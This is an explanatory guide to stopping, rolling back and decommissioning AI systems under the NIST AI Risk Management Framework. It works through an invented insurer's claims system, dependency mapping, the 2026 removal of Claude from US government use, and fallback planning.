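# Taking AI systems out of service: stopping, rolling back and decommissioning under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

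## What the NIST framework asks for

Organisations may take an AI system out of service because it starts making mistakes, its supplier withdraws the underlying model, a regulator objects, or a better product comes along. Some stops last an hour and others are permanent. Either way, someone else must take over the system's work, other software may have relied on its outputs, and its records may matter to a court years later. A careless stop can therefore cause harm, sometimes more than the fault that prompted it.

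The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes general US guidance on taking AI systems out of service. NIST released its framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 law, and NIST does not inspect those who adopt the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that produces outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This includes credit-scoring systems and claims filters as well as chatbots.

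The framework groups work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and whom it affects, "measure" means testing and monitoring it, and "manage" means acting on the results. Each function has categories, which are divided into numbered subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence describing an outcome the organisation should achieve. Two subcategories deal directly with taking systems out of service.

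### GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 2.4

Under GOVERN 1.7 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation has processes and procedures "for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" and in a way "that does not increase risks or decrease the organization's trustworthiness".

Under MANAGE 2.4, organizations should have and apply mechanisms "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Responsibilities for doing so should be "assigned and understood".

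GOVERN 1.7 calls for a standing policy that covers every system, including one that works perfectly but has grown old. An organisation can write this policy before anything goes wrong. MANAGE 2.4 applies to a particular system that has failed or behaved in a way its owners did not intend. A policy is not enough in that case. Someone needs a working means of stopping the system and the authority to use it, and has to know that the job is theirs. MANAGE 2.4 calls for responsibilities to be "understood", so it is not enough to name someone in a document they have never read.

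Both provisions depend on work done elsewhere in the framework. Intended use is the purpose and conditions for which the organisation approved the system, and the organisation records that purpose under MAP 1.1. MAP 1.5 covers risk tolerance, the amount of risk the organisation has decided to bear. An organisation that has skipped these steps has no agreed way to tell that a system has departed from its intended use. A reviewer testing MANAGE 2.4, such as an internal auditor or a regulator, should ask for the statement of intended use before examining how the system is switched off.

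### An invented insurer

The provisions are abstract, so it helps to apply them to an example system. The insurer described here and all its figures are invented.

The organization receives 6,000 claims a day. An AI system decides 4,800 of them (80%) alone, and 40 human assessors handle the other 1,200. At 12 minutes per claim, each assessor's 30 claims take six hours a day, which leaves little time to spare.

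The system runs on another company's language model. That company is the provider, and the insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own operations. The provider's model is an upstream dependency, which the system needs to work. The system also has downstream dependencies, because three other parts of the business use the score it gives each claim. The fraud team's software looks for suspicious patterns in the scores. The finance department uses them in its reserve forecasts, which estimate how much money to set aside for claims. A third program uses them to choose the wording of customer letters.

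### What the verbs mean

Suppose the insurer's system starts refusing valid claims for cracked windscreens. The insurer can respond in several ways, which are easiest to compare side by side.

| Term | Meaning | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Supersede | Put another system, a rule or a person in its place in the decision path | Has assessors decide windscreen claims |
| Disengage | Cut the system off from some or all of its uses while it stays installed | Stops sending it windscreen claims but lets it decide the rest |
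| Deactivate | Stop it from running, temporarily or permanently | Shuts it down, so that no claim gets a score |
| Decommission | Retire it permanently, including its data, access rights, records and obligations | Ends the contract, closes the accounts and settles what to archive |
| Roll back | Return to an earlier release | Reinstalls the release from before the refusals began |

A release here is everything that determines how the system behaves at a given time. It includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompts and settings, the index of documents the system searches, the filters and the surrounding code. Restoring the old prompt but keeping a new model is only a partial rollback.

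Superseding and disengaging usually happen together, because something else has to do the work taken away from a system. If the insurer disengages the system from windscreen claims and arranges nothing else, the claims pile up. The fallback is whatever does the work in the meantime.

NIST's own guidance does not clearly separate deactivating a system from decommissioning it. The Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory of the framework, uses these terms more loosely than the framework itself. Its pages on the *Manage* function explain superseding as "bypassing", write "deactivating/decommissioning" as if the two were the same, and refer to temporary decommissioning. The distinction matters because decommissioning should be permanent, whereas a deactivated system can be back in use within minutes. A system that someone switches off and forgets is a problem because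 it may still hold customer data and working passwords with nobody watching it, even though it no longer makes decisions.

The term "roll back" does not appear in either provision or in the Playbook's entries for them. "Supersede" could cover it, since the older release replaces the newer one. The omission is still odd, because returning to the last good version is often the first thing a software team tries.

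### What the Playbook suggests

For GOVERN 1.7, the Playbook starts from a warning about haste. NIST's *Govern* points out that indiscriminate deletion of a model can itself increase an organisation's risk, since regulations may apply to the system or investigators may later want to examine it. The main suggestion is a decommissioning policy that covers six matters:

- the concerns of users and the community, and the organisation's reputation
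- business continuity and financial risk
- upstream and downstream dependencies
- regulatory requirements, such as rules on keeping data
- possible legal, regulatory, security or forensic investigations
- migration to a replacement, if there is one

For the insurer, most of these require naming who is responsible, such as who will decide the 4,800 claims on the first morning without the system and who will tell the finance department that its forecasts are about to lose an input. The policy should also specify where retired systems and their artefacts are kept and for how long, and which supporting material the organisation must preserve with the model. NIST also suggests tracking how a retirement affects downstream individuals, groups and communities outside the organisation.

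One question in the same entry is who will receive a complaint that the AI has gone wrong, and whether they have authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. This question deserves more prominence than it gets. In many organisations the person who hears complaints will not be the person who can stop the system, and the policy ought to connect them.

An organisation can do this only for systems it knows it has. GOVERN 1.6, the provision just before, calls for an inventory of AI systems, and NIST suggests that retired models may stay in it for a set period. A good inventory also lets the organisation quickly find out how many people its models affect.

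The Playbook suggests eight actions for MANAGE 2.4, about half of which concern the time before anything goes wrong. NIST suggests that organisations regularly review their bypass procedures, including plans for backup systems, and review the incident thresholds that trigger a bypass or shutdown. It also recommends setting protocols, resources and metrics for making that decision. Finally, it suggests putting a proposed stop through change management, an organisation's usual process for checking a technical change before making it, to identify the stop's upstream and downstream effects.

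After the stop, the organisation preserves materials for later review and looks for the root cause. It sets criteria that a repaired component must meet before going back into use, and it retires and preserves components that cannot meet them. Before switching the system back on, the insurer should therefore know what would count as fixing the windscreen problem. If it writes that rule after the shutdown, with 4,800 claims a day waiting, the rule is likely to be lenient.

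NIST also concedes that a departure from intended use "does not always increase risk", and lists five conditions under which removal may be necessary, from the end of a system's life to a risk that nobody can mitigate in time. The provision therefore covers more cases than those that justify removal. A sensible reading is that any departure should prompt a review, and that actual or potential harm should determine how far to go.

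The Playbook is blunter in its entries for MANAGE 2.3, on previously unknown risks, and MANAGE 3.1, on third-party systems. Both include advice to decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances. Taken literally, this means the insurer should permanently retire its claims system after a single bad week. But NIST uses "decommission" loosely, and here it probably means stopping the system and then deciding what to do with it.

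### What the Generative AI Profile adds

On 26 July 2024, NIST released the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the framework for systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile adds actions to many of the framework's subcategories, including six under the two provisions. The insurer should read it because its system runs on a language model.

GV-1.7-001 calls for protocols that make sure the organisation can deactivate a generative system when it needs to. This depends on the system's design as much as on policy. If the claims software cannot complete a payment without a score from the model, the insurer cannot switch off the model without stopping payments, even if it has a written protocol for doing so.

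GV-1.7-002 lists factors to consider at decommissioning. Some, such as data retention and dependencies, repeat the Playbook. The new ones are data leaks after the system is gone, the use of open-source data or models, and users' "emotional entanglement" with the system's functions. Such entanglement rarely arises with a claims filter, but for someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year, the shutdown can be a loss even if the replacement is better by every technical measure.

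Once a developer has published an open model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. It can stop distributing the model and warn people, so telling users is a large part of what "deactivation" can mean for an open model. A deployer that holds its own copy has the advantage that no provider can withdraw it, but the deployer also bears more of the duty to notice faults and act on them.

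The four actions under MANAGE 2.4 are mostly about who tells whom, and when:

- MG-2.4-001 is a communication plan for a shutdown, covering open-source models too. It gives the reasons, workarounds, alternative processes, the removal of users' access and a contact.
- MG-2.4-002 is a procedure for escalating an incident to the organisation's risk management authority once it meets the criteria for disengaging or deactivating the system.
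- MG-2.4-003 is a procedure for repairing the faults that set off an incident response, with timelines for the people affected.
- MG-2.4-004 is a set of specific criteria for deactivation, which the organisation ties to its risk tolerance and reviews regularly.

MG-2.4-004 is the most useful of these to a reviewer. The Playbook already mentions thresholds, but MG-2.4-004 makes the criteria a separate item, so a reviewer can ask the organisation to produce them.

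### What the texts leave open

The organisation still has to define those criteria itself, because the two provisions, their Playbook entries and the Profile's six actions contain no thresholds, time limits or test of whether a stop has succeeded.

NIST describes a typical way to score a risk, which is to multiply its impact by its likelihood, but leaves each organisation to decide what score is unacceptable. If the insurer's system gets one decision in a hundred wrong, it makes 48 wrong decisions a day, and the insurer has to decide whether that is too many. NIST also leaves open how quickly a system must be shut down. If the insurer's system works round the clock, it decides 200 claims an hour, so a shutdown that takes six hours lets through another 1,200 decisions, as many as the assessors make in a day. MG-2.4-003 comes closest to setting a deadline, but its timelines are for the repair,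 and the organisation sets them. Under the texts, the insurer could count the shutdown as a success either when the system stops deciding claims or only when the last of its bad scores has left the reserve forecasts.

The framework sets no time limits because NIST wrote it for everybody. NIST describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", and meant it to suit organisations of all sizes. A time limit that made sense for a claims desk would be far too long for a self-driving car and pointless for a film recommender. The contributors were also unlikely to agree on a number, since there were more than 240 organisations involved over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page at its AI Resource Center.

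The objection is that a framework flexible enough to fit every organisation places no real constraint on any of them. The insurer could set its error threshold at a level it will never reach, name a responsible officer who has never touched the controls, and truthfully report that it has thresholds and assigned responsibilities. It also chooses the threshold itself, even though it would lose money from a shutdown. It could even leave the matter out entirely, because NIST stresses that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and allows organisations to select among the categories and subcategories. A company can therefore say it follows the framework without being able to stop its system quickly.

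This criticism seems right about the text on its own. The usual reply is that the general framework supplies the questions, and sector regulators, who know the systems and can compel answers, supply the rest. In US banking, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers, and has sections on operational resilience, testing and vendors. It is still a framework, but banks will have to answer examiners' questions. The invented insurer is not a bank and would answer to state insurance regulators instead.

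Where no regulator has set the missing figures, the reviewer has to get them from the organisation. For MANAGE 2.4, the reviewer should ask what level of error triggers a stop, how long the stop may take, and how the organisation will confirm that it worked. Each answer should have a date from before the incident and the name of whoever approved it. For GOVERN 1.7, the reviewer should ask for the policy and then for the file on the last system retired under it. If an organisation has run AI for years and has no such file, it has probably been switching systems off without following any policy.

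### The revision, and the change of name

The 2023 text is still current. NIST is rewriting it but does not appear to have published a revision as of early December 2026. NIST notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 2.4 mention none of those subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to expect either to change, although NIST may reword or renumber them for other reasons. A revised Playbook will follow once the framework is finished. An organisation writing a policy now should cite the version as well as the number, "AI RMF 1.0, GOVERN 1.7", so that the reference remains clear if NIST renumbers the framework.

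NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, summarises a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying which responsibilities fall to model developers, deployers and users. For an insurer whose system runs on another company's model, the last item bears directly on who must act under MANAGE 2.4.

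The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which here means artificial intelligence, not the hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities that the phrase normally describes. The usage comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so a federal document about "SI" covers the same systems, including the insurer's claims filter, as one about "AI" would have covered before the order.

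Agencies have applied the order unevenly. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" by its original name. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page uses the new term for a project whose draft still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Giella reports that California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does. An insurer with customers there may receive papers about the same system that call it SI if they are federal and AI if they are from the state, so anyone searching for the rules should try both terms.

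## Finding out what depends on the system

An engineer can switch off most AI systems in minutes, but it takes much longer to find out what else will stop working or keep running with unnoticed errors. NIST tells organisations to consider upstream and downstream dependencies before they retire a system, but gives no method for finding them. A system that has run for several years probably has more dependencies than the organisation thinks.

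### Kinds of dependency

A system depends on data and other models upstream. The insurer's claims system reads policies from one database and photographs of damage from another, and sends both to the provider's language model. Any of the three can change or disappear without the claims team's agreement. When the insurer retires the system, these feeds keep running, and the insurer keeps paying for them, until someone turns them off.

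*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google on maintaining such systems over the long term, gives an example of how upstream data can fail. A company changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, lets its model use both the old and the new ones. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model gets worse, and its maintainers have little evidence of the cause.

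Downstream are the programs that read the system's outputs, such as the insurer's fraud software, reserve forecasts and customer letters.

Staff and procedures also come to depend on a system. The insurer plans shifts and training on the assumption that assessors see only the 1,200 claims the system does not decide, and assessors may get out of practice at handling the rest. The office manual may tell them to ask for receipts whenever a score is above 70. A search of the software will not find that rule, because it exists only on paper and in staff members' memories.

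Contracts create dependencies that the technical team may not know about. The insurer might have promised a car-hire firm a decision on every claim within a day, which it can do only with the system running. Its agreement with the provider might have a notice period or a minimum spend. A contract can also force the insurer to remove the system, if a large customer demands that its suppliers stop using a particular model.

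Purchased software may also contain AI. The program that writes the insurer's letters may call a language model that the vendor added in an update. The insurer has no agreement with that model's maker and may not know that the model is there. NIST's Generative AI Profile says that large models are so hard to train that many products reuse a small number of them. The insurer's system and its planned backup could therefore run on the same model and stop working at the same time.

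### Undeclared consumers and entanglement

Sculley and colleagues used the term "undeclared consumer" for a program that reads a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, a model may write its scores to a shared table or log, and an engineer in another department who needs a measure of risk may use them in a program. Unless the table or log has access controls, the engineer does not have to ask. If the owners then change or remove the model, they can break that program without knowing it exists.

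The same paper describes entanglement, which makes the damage hard to predict. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so changing one changes how much weight all the others carry. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the insurer's system has always scored caravan claims too high, and the fraud team has adjusted its software to compensate. The software now depends on the error. If the insurer removes the score or replaces it with a more accurate one, the adjustment remains and the software starts to miss caravan fraud.

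The paper draws on engineering experience at one company and does not measure how common these problems are. It also predates today's language models, which have added new forms of entanglement. Developers often write prompts by trial and error until a particular model responds as they want, and users learn which of its answers need checking. The prompts and the users' knowledge may not carry over to another model.

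### When the score stops arriving

Suppose the insurer deactivates its claims system to fix the windscreen fault. The fraud team's software uses a score from the system for every claim, from 0 for the lowest risk to 100 for the highest. With the system off, the score field is blank. Years ago, a programmer added a line that turns blanks into zeros, because the software's calculations failed without a number. The software now treats every new claim as the lowest risk, and nobody sees an error message because no step in the code has failed.

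On an ordinary day the software refers 120 of the 6,000 claims (2%) to human investigators, and a quarter of those, 30, turn out to be fraudulent. When every score is zero, it refers none. If nobody else catches them, the insurer pays 30 fraudulent claims a day at $2,000 each, or $60,000. The investigators see an empty queue and may assume that few suspicious claims came in that week.

The finance department will notice even later, because it runs its reserve forecast at the end of the month. If the system was off for three days out of 30, and the forecast rises and falls with the average score, the insurer will set aside 10% too little for that month's claims. The letters program has no wording for a blank, so it stops, and someone calls the IT department within the hour. This failure is the most visible of the three and probably costs the least.

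An alarm for low numbers of referrals would help. If referrals vary at random around 120 a day, their standard deviation is about 11 (the square root of 120), so a day with fewer than 80 would almost never happen by chance. But the alarm would miss a partial stop. If windscreen claims produce a tenth of the referrals, disengaging the system from those claims alone would cut referrals from 120 to 108, which is within the normal daily variation. It would be better to change the fraud software so that it reports a missing score as an error and never turns it into a number.

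### Methods of discovery

The inventory of AI systems is the obvious place to start. NIST's Playbook recommends listing every system, or at least the high-risk ones, and warns that a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. It also suggests that each system's documentation record its upstream and downstream dependencies. For generative systems, the Profile's GV-1.6-003 adds the underlying foundation model, its version and how the organisation gets access to it, details the organisation will need if it has to remove a particular model.

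The action just before it, GV-1.6-002, works against this by having organisations define "any inventory exemptions" for generative AI embedded in application software. Such exemptions are practical because so many office products now include generative features that a full entry for each would make the inventory unmanageable. But exempt products will not appear when the organisation searches the inventory for every use of a model. A reasonable compromise is to exempt embedded AI from the full assessment but still keep one line for each product, with the vendor, the model and the date of the vendor's last answer.

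Even a complete inventory contains only what people have declared. Access logs and network traffic record actual use, such as which accounts read the table of scores and which machines call the provider's model. They are the best means of catching undeclared consumers, but they have several gaps:

- A month of logs will not include a job that runs once a year.
- Ten programs that share one account look like a single reader.
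- If someone exports the scores to a spreadsheet and emails it around, the log records only the export.
- Purchased software may call the model from the vendor's own servers, so that the traffic never crosses the customer's network.
- A customer who reaches a model through a cloud company may see only traffic to the cloud company.

A search of the organisation's code for the model's name or the column that holds the score will find a job that runs once a year. It will miss spreadsheets, names that a program reads from a settings file, and purchased products whose code the buyer cannot read. Code search and logs miss different things, so it is worth using both even when one seems to have found everything.

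Contract review finds some dependencies that the technical methods cannot. It identifies promises like the one to the car-hire firm and gives the organisation a list of vendors to ask about the models in their products. The vendors' answers are limited by what they know about their own suppliers. A review will miss tools that staff signed up for with a company card, and contracts that predate a vendor's AI features may not mention AI.

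A short announced outage is the only one of these methods that shows what happens when the output stops. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes deliberate outages of Chubby, an internal service so dependable that other teams built products that could not run without it. If Chubby has exceeded its reliability target in a quarter, the engineers take it down on purpose to expose such products before a real failure does.

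For the insurer, a one-hour outage would leave about 200 claims waiting, which the system could clear later the same day. People usually judge such a test by waiting for complaints, which can miss failures. Nobody would complain about the fraud software, and the reserve forecast would not run until the end of the month. The insurer should therefore check what each known reader of the scores produced during the hour, and feed blank scores to a copy of any program that runs rarely. Announcing the outage also distorts the result a little, because people prepare for it, but this is acceptable when the alternative is surprising claimants.

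### Removing Claude from the US government

In 2026 the US government faced these problems on a large scale, after it ordered Claude, Anthropic's language model, out of federal and military use. The order followed a contract dispute, not a malfunction. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted a term that allowed all lawful uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and that the company refused the day before.

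On 27 February President Trump directed the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military had six months to phase Claude out.

Claude had reached the military's classified networks through Amazon Web Services and the defence software company Palantir (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). It was still the only AI model available there in mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).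 It did some of this work inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Pentagon developers also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A memo dated 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the detailed instructions. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, reports that officials were to begin with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance within the 180-day limit. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative and came with a plan for reducing the risk.

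#### What made it slow

Much of the search for dependencies began after the order. The Pentagon told contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic, so it was still compiling its dependency map as the deadline approached. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies subcontract to one another, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it really hard to certify their entire supply chain, and gave the example of open-source code that originated with Anthropic. Unlike a live connection to the model, such code keeps running after Anthropic's service is gone and never shows up in traffic to that service. Anyone who writes a removal order should specify whether it covers such code.

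The orders also took months to reach some contractors. The six months from Hegseth's announcement would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in Davies's March memo on 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the new 180-day period, though some had apparently heard earlier. It gave contractors until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and until 1 September to remove the products.

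Replacing the model meant redoing work built around it. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The report, which Air Force Times (2026) carried in March, also describes developers' frustration at losing the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. These dependencies on prompts and agents are an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

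Security approval was another delay. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

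Some of the delay was deliberate. Air Force Times reports that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Some Pentagon staff put off replacing Claude because they were still using it to create automated workflows. Those workflows added dependencies during the phase-out, which suggests that an organisation should ban new uses of a system before it starts listing the existing ones.

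#### The courts, and where things stand

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* (CBS News). She permanently blocked the measures at issue, including the order that federal agencies cut ties with Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another provider.

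The federal appeals court in Washington, DC ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, in a separate case under a different law. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. If the Pentagon eventually loses, a judge could require it and its contractors to undo much of the removal. While a case is open, it makes sense to remove a system in a way that allows its return.

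By then, according to the Pentagon, the removal was largely over. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. These reports concern the Pentagon's own use and do not establish that every contractor has completed the harder task of finding every copy of Claude inside the software it buys.

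### Can the organisation just swap the model?

Some people involved in the removal thought the difficulty was exaggerated. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The technical case for this is good. A standard interface is a layer of software that passes an application's requests to whichever model the operator has chosen. If the application uses one, changing the model means changing one setting.

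Later events partly confirmed this. Michael said in September that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", although Reuters' sources had expected Maven to need rebuilding. If 90% of the classified work had moved less than seven months after the order, Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was too long for most of it. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further in October and said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports Sankar's explanation that users of the platform pick their own models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI.

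Both men have an interest in saying so, because Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch. Neither gave any measurement of operational impact. Still, the claim that a well-designed platform can change models fairly quickly seems right, and even Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model.

A quick swap needs more than the interface, though. The replacement must already have its security approvals, the organisation needs test cases to show that its prompts work with the new model, and no downstream program can rely on quirks of the old one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, told Scientific American that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The insurer could switch its system to another provider's model in five minutes, but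 if the new model scored the same claims ten points lower on average, the fraud software would refer fewer of them, even though every score still arrived on time.

A model is easiest to swap when it has few connections to other systems, but having few connections also makes it less useful. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, gave no access to other programs and could not run agents or work inside an email inbox. Very little can depend on a chatbot like that, so replacing the model behind it should be easy. The same official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. Organisations will keep connecting AI systems to other systems because the connections are useful, so they need to record each connection when they make it.

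### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should ask for a dated dependency map that lists each program, team or contract that relies on the system, what it uses, who is responsible for it and what it does when the output stops. The entry for the insurer's fraud software, for example, has to say that a blank score becomes a zero, not just that the software uses the score. The map should also include purchased products, with the vendors' written answers about which models those products contain. The reviewer should read the list of inventory exemptions alongside the map.

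The date matters because any engineer with access to the scores can make the map out of date in an afternoon. To check the map, the reviewer can pick 20 accounts at random from the recent access logs and look for each one on it. If the map omits one account in ten, the sample will include at least one missing account about 88% of the time. The check takes about an hour, but it cannot reveal readers that don't appear in the logs.

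Finally, the reviewer should ask for proof that someone has tested the map. A good record lists what each dependent program produced while the score was missing, and what the organisation changed as a result. A record that the system was off for an hour and nobody complained is weak evidence, because the insurer's fraud software would pass that test.

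## Building and rehearsing a fallback

A dependency map shows the insurer what will go wrong when the claims system stops, but the insurer also needs another way to decide the 4,800 claims. NIST covers backup plans in MANAGE 2.4, and in MANAGE 2.1 it asks organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems". It also recommends verifying contingency processes for mission-critical systems, including those bought from other companies. None of these entries gives a figure for how much work a fallback must handle or how long it must last, so the insurer has to work out both.

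### The choices

The insurer can have people do the work, apply fixed rules, or switch to another model or provider. It can also do less of the work or none of it.

| Fallback | What it costs | How fast it starts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Wages for spare staff, and time for practice | Minutes for a few claims, months to hire and train more staff | The queue grows, and staff who are out of practice make mistakes |
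| Fixed rules | Writing and updating them, plus some wrong payments | Minutes, if already installed | They mishandle cases nobody foresaw, and fraudsters learn the limits |
| Simpler or older model | Keeping it installed and testing it on current claims | Minutes if it is ready, days or weeks if someone must rebuild it | It is less accurate or out of date, and may have the same fault |
| Second provider | Another contract, and testing every prompt on both models | Minutes if connected and approved, months if not | Its scores differ, or it goes down at the same time |
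| Reduced service | Slower decisions for some customers | Hours, once someone has decided who comes first | People with unusual cases wait longest |
| No service | Every customer waits | At once | Delay does harm, and the backlog remains afterwards |

The start times depend mostly on what the insurer did beforehand, such as testing its prompts on a second provider's model.

Fallback rules can be very simple. The insurer might pay any windscreen claim under $500 if the policy is valid and the customer has not claimed in the past year, and send all other claims to an assessor. A rule that can approve claims but never refuse them suits an emergency, because wrongly paying a few hundred dollars usually does less harm than wrongly refusing a customer. The rule should expire after a few weeks, though, because repair shops will notice that bills just under $500 are paid without review.

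A simpler model might use a dozen facts about each claim and run on the insurer's own computers, so it would keep working if the provider's service failed. An earlier release of the same system can also serve as the fallback if it does not have the fault that prompted the stop.

An insurer running a reduced service has to choose whose claims come first. If it handles only the claims that its rules can settle, people with complicated losses wait longest, and some of them will need the money most. Putting a flooded home ahead of a scratched bumper is fairer, but someone has to read the claims to rank them. An insurer can stop service entirely for a few hours at most, whereas a shop can switch off its product recommendations and lose only a few sales.

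### How many claims people can take over

The system's 4,800 daily decisions would take assessors 960 hours at 12 minutes each. An assessor has six productive hours a day, so the insurer would need 160 assessors on top of the 40 it employs, and it won't keep that many trained people idle in case of a shutdown.

Suppose instead that rules settle 2,400 of each day's claims and the assessors settle another 400 by each working two extra hours. The other 2,000 wait, so after five days the backlog is 10,000 claims.

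If the system then returns and takes only new claims, the assessors can clear the backlog in 25 days at 400 claims a day. A five-day stop therefore means 30 days of overtime for them. A customer at the back of the queue waits almost a month, and the insurer breaks its one-day promise to the car-hire firm on the first day unless it puts that firm's claims ahead of everyone else's.

These figures are sensitive to small delays because the assessors have little spare time. If they get tired and take 13 minutes per claim, they also fall behind on their ordinary 1,200 claims. The backlog after five days is only slightly larger, at about 10,600, but it takes 38 days to clear.

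The restored system could clear the backlog much faster, but the insurer stopped it for making mistakes and may want people to decide the claims that piled up. If the system never comes back, the backlog grows by 2,000 claims a day until the insurer finds a replacement or hires more staff.

Five days may also be optimistic. Organisations used to recover from cyberattacks and similar incidents within a day or two but now often need weeks or months, according to NIST's guide to responding to them, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). An insurer should plan for a stop of that length if its claims system is attacked.

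### Whether people can still do the work

The calculation assumes that assessors still decide claims as well as they did before the insurer had the system, but they may not if they have had no practice.

The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after.

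Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is a large fall for three months, and lost skill may not explain all of it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so they could not tell whether the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas or had spent less time looking.

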